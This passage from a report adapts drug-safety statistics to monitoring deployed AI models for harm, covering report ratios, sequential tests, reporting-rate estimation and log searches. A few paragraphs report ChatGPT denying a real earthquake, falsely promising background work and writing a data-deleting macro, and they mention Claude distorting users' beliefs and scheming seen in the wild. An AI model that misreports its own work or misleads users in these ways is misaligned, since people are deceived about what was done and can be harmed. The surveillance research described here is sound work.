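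*Post-marketing safety surveillance of tetanus, diphtheria, and acellular pertussis (Tdap) vaccine* corrects for multiple tests within each subgroup, but notes that this doesn't control errors across all the subgroups together. Fusaroli and colleagues suggest a 99% interval as one way to reduce false alarms. For the Swahili reports, that interval starts at 0.9, so the signal would fail this stricter test.

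The developer can instead keep the looser rule and test each signal again on later reports. A split that arose by chance is unlikely to recur, but a real fault should keep producing reports. Retesting delays the decision by weeks for a language with few speakers, so staff should read the original reports immediately when the possible harm is severe.

Many languages will have too few reports for any test. If the shares were the same as in the Swahili example, a language would need about 35 reports on each side before the interval typically excluded 1. The developer could combine reports from smaller languages in which the model performs similarly, but a fault in only one of them might then go undetected.

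Some ways of splitting reports introduce new errors. The cancer drug pembrolizumab can damage the heart, and Fusaroli and colleagues found 359 reports of heart failure with it, against an expected 152. When they kept only serious reports, they found 261 against an expected 291, and the signal disappeared. Patients with cancer are so ill that even their reports of mild reactions often count as serious, so the remaining reports on the drug included many that had nothing to do with the heart. A developer that analysed only reports its triage had marked as severe could make the same mistake, for instance with a model that hospitals use.

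An ordinary ratio doesn't rule out a fault either. VigiBase holds 31 reports of sensitivity to sunlight with the asthma drug montelukast, fewer than the 37 expected. Yet the Uppsala Monitoring Centre identified a signal in 2009 from 16 cases. Montelukast was the only suspected drug in 15 of them. Four patients recovered after stopping it, and the reaction returned in two of those four when they took it again.

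### Publicity, novelty, masking and duplicates

Publicity can create a signal where there is no harm. Up to 1998, VigiBase held one report of autism after the MMR vaccine. In 1999, after a fraudulent paper had claimed a link, it received 42, when 0.4 were expected. The attention also raised the ratios for autism with other vaccines. Posts about a chatbot's supposed fault could have the same effect within hours. Analysts can plot the ROR by day and compare it with the date of the coverage, but a jump doesn't prove the reports false, because publicity can also help people recognise a real harm.

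The Weber effect is the tendency of reports on a new drug to rise for about two years after launch and then fall, even if people use the drug just as much. Chen and colleagues' figures for Spiriva Respimat also rise and then fall, but on a different schedule. The first reports date from 2008, and the yearly total was still 28 in 2016, before peaking at 758 in 2018 and falling to 244 in 2024. The figures don't include the number of users, so changes in sales may explain much of the rise and fall.

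A similar burst after an AI release would probably last days or weeks. The effect would cancel out of the ROR if novelty made users report every fault more readily, but not if people tested the new model for one famous fault. Developers should therefore compare a model's first month with its predecessor's first month where possible.

Masking occurs when so many reports of a harm involve one product that the harm looks normal for all the others. Statins can cause rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle, and appear in 43% of the rhabdomyolysis reports in VigiBase. By 2003 there were 15 such reports for the antidepressant venlafaxine, but because of the statin reports, the expected number was 23. No signal appeared until 2010. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed the statin reports, 14 reports remained against an expected 6, and the signal was visible in 2003. A developer whose older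 model was notorious for flattery could similarly miss a milder version of that fault in a new model, so it should repeat the analysis without the older model's reports.

Duplicate reports make counts look more certain than they are. Chen and colleagues removed 3.7 million of the 22.4 million records they took from the American database FAERS, or about one in six, as duplicates. In AI reporting, one user might complain through the button, by email and on social media, and hundreds of others might send the same screenshot. If three of the 12 Swahili reports were duplicates, the ROR would fall to 3.7, and the lower end of its interval would be 0.9.

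People can also file separate reports for a shared purpose. VigiBase held 886 reports of anhedonia, a loss of pleasure, with the cancer drug docetaxel, compared with the 101 that Fusaroli and colleagues expected. Of these reports, 95% listed the same seven complaints, a combination found in only six other reports in the database. A lawsuit probably prompted this cluster of reports. Without that cluster, 67 reports remained, fewer than the 97 expected.

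An organised campaign against an AI model would be harder to recognise, because a language model can write a thousand complaints in different words. A campaign could also hide a fault. In the Swahili example, adding 100 complaints about anything else in the new model would reduce the ROR from 4.9 to 1.4. The developer can check its logs to see whether the reported conversations took place, but this won't work for anonymous reports or reports from people harmed by someone else's use. Staff should leave a suspicious batch out of the calculation but still read a sample of it, because some campaigns concern real harms.

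### Claude's overlapping bugs

Several faults at once can produce reports that seem to contradict each other. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic traced the problem to three bugs in how it served the models (*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, 2025). Each bug caused different symptoms at different rates, which produced "a confusing mix of reports" (quoted in InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025).

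One bug sent some requests to the wrong type of server from August 5 to September 4, and grew worse from August 29, according to Anthropic's status record, *Model output quality* (2025). In the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. Starting on August 25, a second bug, a faulty setting on servers with Google's TPU chips, corrupted some answers from Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. The third bug was in a compiler, the software that prepares a model's calculations for a chip, and affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

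About 30% of people using the coding tool Claude Code had at least one message sent to the wrong server. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so one programmer could get bad answers all afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing.

Anthropic's own tests didn't reveal the problem, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, according to passages Willison quotes in *Anthropic*. The company also had no clear way to connect the complaints with its recent changes.

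Stratifying reports by platform would probably have helped detect the routing bug. At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong server on Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service that sells access to Claude, and below 0.0004% did on Google's Vertex AI. Analysts could have compared complaints about answer quality with other complaints, separately for each service. Anthropic presumably receives fewer complaints from cloud customers, but that wouldn't affect the comparison if it received proportionally fewer of every type. A high reporting odds ratio (ROR) for quality complaints on Anthropic's own service would have suggested a problem with how the company was running the model.

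Splitting by service would have done less to identify the TPU bug. Users don't know which chip produced an answer, so each report would have needed an automatic record of the server, model version and software settings. Staff would also have needed to separate reports of garbled text from vaguer complaints that Claude had become worse. They could then have made a table for each type of server, but they wouldn't have known which of many possible splits mattered, and some of the tables would have produced false alarms.

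Knowing the platform would have helped only partly when Claude Code had similar trouble in spring 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning on March 4. On March 26 it introduced a bug that repeatedly erased the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. On April 16 it added an instruction to write shorter answers, which made the model worse at coding.

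The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March and at first couldn't tell the complaints from normal variation. Comparing Claude Code with direct access to the model would have shown that only Claude Code was affected. But finding the memory bug required comparing sessions that had been idle for an hour with those that had not. A developer's table may therefore be most useful if it treats each recent change as a "product" and records exactly which sessions the change reached.

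Anthropic says users helped it find these faults by sending feedback or posting reproducible examples. A bug that mainly affected shopkeepers would probably have taken longer to find.

### Correcting public counts of AI incidents

Outside researchers usually lack such records and have to work with public incident databases. Two proposals from 2026 try to correct those counts.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, recommend estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods, then comparing how much each grew. If harm grows faster than use, the model or its circumstances may have become more dangerous. This comparison has an advantage similar to the ROR's. If people report one harm in 50 in both years, that unknown reporting rate cancels out. But if they begin to report one in 25, the number of reports doubles without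 any change in harm.

Their example, conversations in which chatbots encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it, shows how unreliable the raw counts are. The AI Incident Database held two matching entries for 2024, with one case each. For 2025 it held 12, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 were individual cases and three were safety tests. Most of the 2025 cases must have come from the other three entries, which summarised wider problems, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. The increase therefore doesn't show that the harm itself grew five-thousandfold.

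Analysts give each estimate a range to allow for such uncertainty. For example, harm per use might appear to double when each of the four estimates used to calculate the change could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, the chance that harm per use really rose is about 84%. Mengesha and colleagues advise giving no estimate when the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom. This prevents false precision, but the harms and places with the least data will most often be left without estimates.

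Abraham and colleagues correct incident counts for reporting delay and media attention. The 75 self-driving car incidents they studied took an average of 170 days to reach the public record, so recent months look safer than they were. If 40% of incidents usually appear within a month, 20 reports from the past month suggest that about 50 incidents occurred. They then divide the estimated number of incidents by miles driven and use statistical models to look for lasting changes in the rate.

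Reporting delays would matter to a developer too. Users may report a deleted folder the same day, but a delusion may take months to develop and be recognised. If only half of the delusions linked to a new model have been reported so far, but nearly all of its other harms have, the model's ROR for delusions will be about half its true value.

For fraud using deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues also adjust for worldwide Google searches for the word "deepfake". This could remove part of a real increase, because people search more when fraud becomes more common. The adjustment would also miss public attention in languages that use another word. Their measure of exposure is even weaker because it counts how many people have starred eight deepfake programs on the software site GitHub, not how many use them.

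They conclude that such models can't determine risk on their own, even for self-driving cars, where California's mandatory collision reports provide a check. They propose that experts use the corrected figures to judge whether a harm is rare, spreading or established. With its logs, a developer could make the same corrections more accurately to its own reports.

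## Testing for harm to a group whose reporting rate is unknown

A reporting odds ratio can show that false payment confirmations make up a larger share of Swahili complaints than of other complaints, but it can't show whether a model harms Swahili speakers more often than other users. That comparison depends on how many people in each group use the model. A developer can add usage to the calculation, but then Swahili speakers' reporting rate no longer cancels out.

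In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) proposed a test that compares a group's share of reports with its share of users. They also worked out what the result implies about harm when groups report at different rates.

### From reports to relative risk

The reference population is everyone exposed to the product, such as all users of a chatbot. A group's report-to-incidence ratio is the number of reports it sends divided by the number of harms it suffers. Mistaken reports count too, so a group that sends many of them can have a high ratio even if it reports few of the harms it suffers.

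Suppose a group contains *n* of the *N* users, suffers *h* of the *H* harms and sends *s* of the *S* reports. Then:

over-representation among reports = (*s*/*S*) ÷ (*n*/*N*)

relative reporting rate = (*s*/*h*) ÷ (*S*/*H*)

relative risk = (*h*/*n*) ÷ (*H*/*N*)

When the over-representation is divided by the relative reporting rate, *s* and *S* cancel:

(*s*/*S*) × (*N*/*n*) × (*h*/*s*) × (*S*/*H*) = (*h*/*n*) × (*N*/*H*)

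The right-hand side is the relative risk, so

relative risk = over-representation ÷ relative reporting rate.

For example, if people over 70 are 4% of a chatbot's users and send 7% of the reports, they are over-represented by a factor of 1.75. If they report as readily as the average user, they suffer harm 1.75 times as often. Dai and colleagues also use a figure of 1.75, and suppose that no group's reporting rate is more than 25% above average. The relative risk is then at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4.

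The developer therefore needs only an upper limit on the group's relative reporting rate, but can't confirm that limit from the reports. If people over 70 report twice as readily as average, their relative risk is about 0.9, meaning the chatbot harms them slightly less often than it harms others.

The same paper also derives a minimum for the share of a group that suffered harm. If the over-representation is at least *β*, unharmed members report at *f* times the average rate for all users, and harmed members report at *t* times that rate, then

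share harmed ≥ (*β* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*).

In the paper's example, *β* is 1.5, *f* is 1 and *t* is 2, so at least half the group suffered harm. Those values would be unusual for a rare harm, because the average reporting rate includes people who have nothing to report. If 1% of users suffer a harm and only they report it, *f* is 0 and *t* is about 100, so the minimum share of the group harmed falls to 1.5%.

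### Checking after every report

To catch a problem as soon as it shows up in the reports, a developer will check them repeatedly, but ordinary statistical tests assume a single check. If nothing is wrong, a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each check has about a 19% chance of producing at least one over ten evenly spaced checks. With 100 checks, the chance is about 37%, and an analyst who never stops checking will eventually get a false alarm.

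Sequential tests allow these repeated checks. The version that performed best overall for Dai and colleagues works like a series of bets. The analyst starts with an imaginary dollar and, before each report arrives, bets that it will come from the group. The payouts are set so that the analyst can't expect to make money unless the group is over-represented by more than a chosen factor, *β*.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and the developer wants to know whether it sends more than twice its share of reports, or 20%. With a medium-sized bet, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.4 and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. If the group sends exactly 20% of reports, the average multiplier is

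0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1,

so the analyst gains nothing on average. If the group sends 40% of reports, the dollar typically grows to $10 after about 32 reports.

A gambler whose bets are fair or unfavourable has at most a 10% chance of multiplying their starting money by ten, however long the game lasts (Ville's inequality). An analyst who raises the alarm at $10 therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false one, even if they check after every report.

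In general, each report multiplies the money by

1 + *λ*(*x* − *βm*),

where *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, *m* is the group's share of users, and *λ* is the size of the bet. In the example, *βm* is 0.2 and *λ* is 0.5. The real test adjusts *λ* as it goes, using only earlier reports, and bets more when the group keeps appearing.

To test many groups at once, the analyst multiplies the threshold by the number of groups. With 29 groups, the money for each would need to reach $290 instead of $10, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at most 10%. Because the money grows by multiplication, the higher threshold delays detection only moderately. The group in the example would need about 79 reports instead of 32, or about 99 if there were 115 groups.

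Vaccine safety monitoring uses sequential tests, such as the maximised sequential probability ratio test that Martin Kulldorff and colleagues described in 2011. These tests usually compare the number of cases with the number expected from the historical rate of the same symptom, sometimes within subgroups, and generally don't model differences in reporting. Many AI harms have no historical rate to use.

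### Myocarditis reports

Dai and colleagues first tried their test on reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination in VAERS, the US vaccine database. They divided people into 29 groups by age, sex or both, and used official vaccination figures to estimate each group's share of the vaccinated population. They allowed a 10% chance of at least one false alarm and initially set *β* to 2, assuming that no group sent mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate.

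They then ran the reports through the betting test in order of arrival. It flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports in total, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. When they raised *β* to 3, the flags came after 80 and 302 reports, only 13 and seven days later respectively.

The vaccine was not authorised for 12- to 15-year-olds until 10 May, so the alarm for boys probably came from reports about 16- and 17-year-olds. This also helps explain why the alarm for boys came later than the one for young men. An AI developer would see a similar delay for a language that few users wrote in when a model was released.

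Doctors' case studies had already suggested looking for myocarditis, so the test didn't have to pick it out from thousands of conditions. The official figures gave vaccinations by age and by sex separately, and the researchers multiplied the two to estimate the combined groups. These estimates would be wrong if, for example, the proportion of women among vaccinated people varied with age. The order of the reports also affected how soon the betting test flagged a group. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, the test had flagged a group by the 100th report in about 80 of the shuffles.

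### Mortgage refusals

The second experiment used American mortgage applications from 2019, in which journalists had already found racial disparities. Applicants counted as harmed if they were refused despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. The data covered about 183,000 refused applicants at three of the largest lenders, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age.

These applicants had not sent reports, so Dai and colleagues simulated the reports. In one version, 90% of refused applicants with healthy finances reported, but only 10% of those with the worst finances did. In another, every refused applicant reported. In the last, applicants with the worst finances were the most likely to report and those with healthy finances the least likely, so most reports did not describe the harm in question.

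The table shows the average number of reports before the betting test's first alarm, with the flagged group's true relative risk in brackets.

| Who reported | *β* = 1.2 | *β* = 1.4 | *β* = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly those with healthy finances | 638 (1.70) | 1,542 (1.77) | 16,425 (1.98) |
| Everyone refused | 519 (1.65) | 1,073 (1.72) | 9,977 (1.89) |
| Mostly those with poor finances | 403 (1.65) | 718 (1.68) | 4,629 (1.76) |

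On average, the flagged groups had suffered the harm far more often than other applicants, even when many of the reports were mistaken. But raising *β* from 1.2 to 1.8 meant that the test needed 11 to 26 times as many reports. Analysts can validly retest the same reports with a higher *β*, so the researchers recommend starting with a low value.

A simpler test, which counts each group's reports and relies on an approximation, was faster but less dependable. With *β* at 1.6 and mostly poor applicants reporting, it raised its first alarm after an average of 271 reports, against 1,688 for the betting test. But the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. A stricter version of the counting test was slower than the betting test in every comparison.

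In the simulation, whether applicants reported depended only on their finances, so two people in the same financial position were equally likely to report regardless of race, sex or age. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when one group distrusts the reporting system or can't read the form, which is the problem that most concerns AI developers.

### When a harmed group rarely reports

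Suppose Hausa speakers make up 4% of a chatbot's users, suffer harm at twice the average rate, and report it at a quarter of the average rate. Their over-representation is 2 × 0.25, or 0.5, so they send only 2% of the reports. The test does not flag them, and collecting more reports won't help, because Hausa speakers will still send less than their share. At that reporting rate, they would have to suffer harm at seven times the average rate to reach an over-representation of 1.75.

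Drug-safety data can be at least this uneven. *Global epidemiology of vaccine-associated intussusception in children and adolescents, 1968 to 2024* counted 11,152 post-vaccination reports of intussusception, a condition in which part of the bowel slides into the next part. The Americas sent 74% of them, the African Region sent 56 (0.5%), and the Eastern Mediterranean sent four. The study suggests that weak monitoring systems may explain the low numbers from Africa and Southeast Asia. Applied to these reports, the test would raise no alarm for Africa, even if the vaccines caused more harm there.

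If the developer knew that Hausa speakers reported at a quarter of the average rate, it could correct for this. To look for a relative risk above 1.4, it would set *β* for that group at 1.4 × 0.25, or 0.35, and an over-representation of 0.5 would eventually set off an alarm. But the correction depends on an accurate estimate of the reporting rate. If the true rate were half the average, the same over-representation would mean a relative risk of 1, and the alarm would be false.

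Harm to a small group takes longer to detect, even when its members report at a normal rate. In the earlier example, a group with 10% of users sent 40% of reports, and the test with 29 groups needed about 79 reports in total. A group with 1% of users that sent 4% of reports would be over-represented to the same degree, but with the same size of bet the test would need about 900 reports. In both cases the group would have sent between 30 and 40 reports, but the smaller group would take much longer to send that many.

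Developers can monitor a group that rarely reports by comparing its current reports with its past ones. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, using sequential tests to check whether topics in 137,154 Reddit posts had become substantially more common than before. Run on past posts, the tests detected a rise in emotional engagement with ChatGPT as early as October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the issue.

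If Hausa speakers' share of reports doubled while their share of use stayed the same, a developer would have reason to investigate, even if their share of reports was still low. Their reporting rate cancels out of this comparison as long as it changes no more than everyone else's. A translated reporting form or a local news story would make it change more. The developer also can't use this comparison to detect a harm that has been equally bad since launch.

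The same Reddit study shows why over-representation alone can mislead. In the week after GPT-5's release in August 2025, at least 30.5% of the complaints about it involved emotional engagement, while an OpenAI study found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. The first share is about 16 times the second, but that doesn't mean the release harmed these users 16 times as often, because someone who has lost a companion may be much more likely to post than someone who gets worse help with spreadsheets. The 1.9% figure also counts messages rather than users, and Dai and colleagues note that people who post on Reddit tend to be young, male, white and educated.

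In their paper on aggregated individual reporting, Dai and colleagues describe three ways to handle unequal reporting. An organisation can take the reports as they are, assume a limit on how much reporting rates differ, or look for outside information, for instance by verifying some reports. If a group may report at a quarter of the average rate, the organisation needs outside information to know how far to correct the results.

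### Estimating reporting rates from duplicates

Several people sometimes report the same problem, and those duplicates contain information about how readily people report. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used them to study New York's 311 service, through which residents tell the city about problems such as fallen trees. The first report shows that a problem exists. The reports that follow show how quickly people report a problem of that kind:

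reporting rate = further reports ÷ total time between first report and inspection

Suppose ten damaged trees each wait 20 days for an inspection after their first report, and residents send ten further reports in total. That is ten reports over 200 tree-days, or 0.05 per tree per day. Each tree therefore gets a report every 20 days on average, so the first one probably also took about 20 days to arrive.

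The city's parks department received 223,416 requests about street trees in the three years to June 2020. Inspectors followed up 140,057 of them and linked these to 98,994 separate incidents, an average of 1.41 reports per incident.

Liu and colleagues found that people in Manhattan reported incidents about twice as fast as people in Queens, after allowing for the type of incident and the time residents had to send duplicate reports before an inspection. People in Manhattan took an average of 2.2 days to report a hazardous tree in poor condition, compared with 4.3 days in Queens. For a typical problem with roots, sewers or pavements, the delays were 111 and 221 days. Duplicate counts alone would have suggested the opposite, because Manhattan had 1.12 reports per incident and Queens had 1.31. But inspectors typically arrived after 2.25 days in Manhattan and 5.5 days in Queens, so residents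 of Queens had more time to send duplicates.

These delays affect whether anyone reports a problem at all. If a root problem lasted only 30 days, the same rates would give it a 24% chance of being reported in Manhattan and 13% in Queens.

Neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents tended to report faster, although each of these links was modest. The researchers tested their predicted delays on damage from Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit the city in August 2020, because they knew roughly when that damage had occurred. When they sorted incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the correlation between the groups' average predicted and actual delays was 0.88. For individual incidents it was only 0.20, so the method is much better at comparing groups than at predicting how long one incident will go unreported.

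The method assumes that different people can encounter the same incident and report it independently. Liu and colleagues say it suits potholes but not bed bugs in a flat, and suggest it could also be used for software bugs. It should therefore suit an AI service that stops working for everyone, but not a month-long conversation that strengthens one man's delusions, because nobody else can see that conversation.

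Many AI faults fall between these extremes. An AI may tell several parents in Kano the same wrong dose of paracetamol, each in a separate conversation. The number of duplicate reports then depends on how many parents ask the question as well as how readily they report the answer. A developer would have to divide the number of reports by the number of similar conversations. It would also have to exclude periods when a viral post had prompted people to report, since those reports would not be independent.

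Duplicates can also help a developer estimate how many faults it hasn't discovered. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) uses the share of reports that describe a fault nobody else has reported. In an invented example, if 60 of 200 Hausa reports describe such faults, the next Hausa report has roughly a 30% chance of describing a new one. If only 20 of 2,000 English reports do, the chance for the next English report is about 1%. Someone with time to read one more report should therefore choose the Hausa one.

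The method needs no reporting rate, but it covers only the kinds of fault that people report. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call the estimate an upper bound, but this holds only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 50 reports, the estimate fell below the true figure 43% of the time. The calculation is also impossible if the developer keeps only one entry per fault, so staff who merge duplicates should record how many people reported each fault.

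### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch. Software engineers have used the same idea to estimate the number of faults in a program from the overlap between independent inspectors' findings. If one source finds *A* harms, another finds *B*, and *C* harms appear in both, the estimated total is

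*A* × *B*/*C*.

Suppose a chatbot's report button collects 60 harms from Hausa speakers in a month. A separate survey of Hausa speakers finds 50 harms, ten of which were also reported through the button. The estimated total is 60 × 50/10, or 300, so the button captured about 20%. If the same method gave 40% for English speakers, Hausa speakers would be reporting harms at about half the rate of English speakers.

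The estimate is rough because the overlap is only ten. The button's true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%, which would put the total between about 180 and 530 harms.

The method assumes that appearing in one source doesn't make a harm more or less likely to appear in the other. A developer's existing channels often don't meet this condition. Someone determined enough to email support may also press the button, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Allan Brooks, for instance, emailed OpenAI's support desk and was told to press thumbs-down. People who post on Reddit because they distrust the company might never use its button, which would have the opposite effect.

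A survey of randomly chosen users comes closer to independence because the developer chooses whom to ask, but people who answer surveys may also be more willing to report. Staff must also be able to tell when two accounts describe the same harm, which is difficult if either is anonymous. Neither source would include harms that users never recognised, so the method estimates how readily people report the harms they notice.

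### Comparing reports with a direct count

The most direct way to estimate a reporting rate is to count the harms in a sample of people and compare the count with the reports. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) did this for two kinds of eye drops, a glaucoma treatment and artificial tears. The researchers all worked for the manufacturer, which telephoned 458 patients in Peru three times each and recorded 129 reactions. It then compared the number of reactions per daily dose with the spontaneous reports it had received from across Latin America.

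By this measure, the company received about one report for every 17,000 reactions to the glaucoma drops and one for every 28,000 reactions to the artificial tears. These rates are far lower than those in most studies of under-reporting. The comparison is not entirely fair, because all the reactions recorded by telephone were mild, and few people would report brief stinging unless someone asked. The calculation also assumes that patients used every dose the company sold.

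A developer needs relative reporting rates more than absolute ones, and the same data show how unstable relative rates can be. Excluding ten reports that gave no age, people over 60 seemed to report reactions to the glaucoma drops about 2.7 times as readily as younger adults. For the artificial tears, younger adults seemed to report more readily, by about the same factor. The reversal may be due to small numbers or to differences between patients in Peru and those in the other countries. Measuring a group's reporting rate for one product or harm and applying it to all the others would be unwise.

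The comparison assumes that the direct count finds harms equally well in every group and that the sampled people resemble everyone who could report. The harms compared should also be similar in severity. About a quarter of the spontaneous reports that gave a severity described a moderate or severe reaction, whereas the telephone calls found none.

AI developers can sometimes meet these conditions with little effort when something fails visibly. Suppose logs show that an outage interrupted 10,000 English conversations and 1,000 Swahili ones, and the company receives 200 reports in English and five in Swahili. The reporting rates are 2% and 0.5%, so Swahili speakers reported a quarter as often. With only five reports, their true rate could be from about 0.2% to 1.2%, but data from several outages would give a better estimate. An outage is much easier to notice than a wrong dose, so these rates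 would be a poor guide to how often people report harms that they often fail to recognise. For those, the developer would need to search its logs for the harm itself.

Outside researchers usually can't make this comparison. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looked for signs of deceptive AI behaviour in posts on X, concluded that the true rate was almost certainly higher than its data suggested. But it could not estimate how much higher without developers' internal monitoring data.

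### What developers know about their users

Every version of the test needs each group's share of the reference population. Unlike most drug safety monitors, an AI developer that hosts its own model can usually get these shares from its logs, broken down by language, country, product and model version.

The developer still has to decide whether to compare a group's share of reports with its share of users or its share of conversations. If Swahili speakers are 2% of users, have 0.5% of conversations and send 1% of reports, they are under-represented relative to their share of users but over-represented relative to their share of conversations. The share of conversations is the better measure for a fault that can occur in any answer, such as an invented dose, while the share of users is better for a harm that builds up over months, such as a delusion. The developer should choose the measure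 before it sees the results, and update the shares as usage changes.

Groups can also be defined by something other than demographics. Dai and colleagues suggest testing batches of a medicine for manufacturing faults, and a developer could similarly test types of server. Server types are easier to test than languages because users rarely know which server answered them, so they have no reason to report at different rates.

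Harm to groups defined by income, education or ethnicity is harder to test for, because developers may not know these details about their users and have good privacy reasons not to collect them, particularly alongside conversations about people's health or finances. Asking for ethnicity on the report form would not be enough, because it would give each group's share of the reports but not of the users. It might also discourage the people whose reports are already missing.

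A voluntary, anonymous survey could estimate both shares without adding these details to anyone's account, although people who distrust the company might not answer. A developer could also use area statistics, as Haendler and Heimer did for bank complaints, without asking individuals anything, but this requires a location. For small groups, even anonymous totals can identify someone, so a developer may have to combine several groups.

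## Finding misbehaviour without waiting for reports

A developer that hosts its own model can also search its logs, which include the conversations of people who never report anything. Drug regulators search medical records for the same reason, and call this active surveillance.

### The Sentinel system

The FDA launched Sentinel in 2007 to monitor drug safety. The system links the databases of American health plans, which record the care they pay for. According to *Learning to Share Health Care Data*, the plans' common data format covers enrolment, demographics, use of health services, pharmacy records, laboratory results, vital signs and deaths.

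Because every plan uses the same format, the FDA can ask them all the same question. To find out whether a new blood thinner causes more bleeding than an old one, analysts define who counts as a new user of each drug and which diagnosis codes count as a bleed. They send the plans a program that applies these definitions. Each plan runs the program on its own records and returns totals, so patients' files stay where they are. The analysts then compare the number of bleeds per day of treatment for the two drugs.

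*Developing a Standardized and Reusable Method to Link Distributed Health Plan Databases* lists under-reporting and the lack of a count of how many people take a drug among the known limits of FAERS, the FDA's database of spontaneous reports. Sentinel's data include patients who bled after taking a drug, even if nobody suspected the drug, as well as all the patients who took it without bleeding.

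The blood thinner dabigatran, which the FDA approved in 2010, shows the benefit. The agency received many reports of serious bleeding. But in 2012 it searched records through Sentinel's pilot programme and found that new users of dabigatran did not seem to bleed more often than new users of warfarin, the older drug. Doctors had probably reported bleeding more readily because dabigatran was new. The comparison didn't adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. In 2014 a larger FDA study of Medicare records found that, among people aged 65 and over, dabigatran caused less bleeding inside the skull than warfarin but more in the stomach and gut, a difference the first search had missed.

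Active surveillance usually finds more harms than spontaneous reporting, but the advantage may be smaller for severe ones. *Active monitoring vs. spontaneous reporting of antineoplastic drug–related adverse drug reactions* compared the two methods for cancer drugs in the Chinese hospital system. Over the same period, active monitoring found 160 reactions and spontaneous reporting found 50. Most of the difference was in mild reactions (95 versus 15), while the counts for severe reactions were closer (20 versus 15). Active monitoring also found reactions sooner, after an average of 4.2 days compared with 10.7.

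Medical records have gaps too. Sentinel's health plans often don't systematically record deaths or their causes, so a drug that made people's hearts stop at home could go unnoticed. People whose insurer doesn't take part are missing. Records can also mislead about cause. *Summaries of harms in systematic reviews are unreliable Paper 1* gives the example of hormone replacement therapy for heart disease after the menopause. Observational studies suggested that it did no harm, but large randomised trials then found more cardiovascular events.

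Spontaneous reporting is cheaper, reaches more people and can give early notice of new or rare harms, according to *Discrepancies in regulations in post-marketing safety surveillance of drug-device combination products*. It also lets people describe things that no analyst has thought to look for. A search of diagnosis codes would probably have missed the electric-shock sensations that patients felt when they stopped taking paroxetine.

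### OpenAI's search for worsening moods

Conversation logs have no diagnosis codes, so a developer needs another sign that something went wrong. Sheahan (2026) explains in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that OpenAI has used the user's mood as that sign.

OpenAI uses reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations for those in which the user became more upset, frustrated or discouraged. For each one, a model checks whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might explain the change. If so, it describes the fault, quotes the evidence and notes the apparent effect on the user. Models then group the findings into common themes. The search covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models.

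In one case, a user felt a strong earthquake and asked where its centre was. ChatGPT named a different, much weaker earthquake and, when the user objected, insisted that there had been no recent earthquake nearby. In another case, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background and gave delivery times, then said after several hours that it couldn't do the work. A third user asked for a spreadsheet macro and received one that deleted entire rows of data without a warning or a backup. The users seemed not to have noticed some of the faults.

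Models were about twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, in conversations where the mood worsened as in others. Searching only those conversations is therefore more efficient, but it may still miss most of the violations. Suppose the mood worsens in 5,000 of 100,000 conversations. If models break the rules in 2% of those and 1% of the rest, the search covers 100 violations and misses 950. Sheahan does not give the real percentages.

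OpenAI also tested how well different models judged conversations. It built a test set from real conversations and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Human experts labelled how serious each problem was, and the models rated severity from 0 to 7. GPT-5 came closest to the experts' ratings and was the best at finding real problems without false alarms, followed by o3 and then o1. Giving a model more time to think helped less than using a stronger model. GPT-5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so a search run today should be more accurate.

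The test set contained a far higher proportion of bad behaviour than ordinary use does, which makes judges look more reliable than they would be in practice. Suppose a judge catches 80% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. If half the conversations are bad, 98% of its flags are correct, but if one in a thousand is bad, only 4% are. Grouping the findings helps because staff can read a few conversations from each group before deciding whether the problem is real.

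Sheahan says the judges worked in multiple languages but gives no accuracy figures by language. Other model judges perform unevenly across languages, so OpenAI can't assume that a judge that works in English also works in Hausa.

Anthropic has searched Claude's logs for harm whether or not users seemed unhappy. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might be distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users rated conversations higher when this risk was greater.

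### When users like the fault

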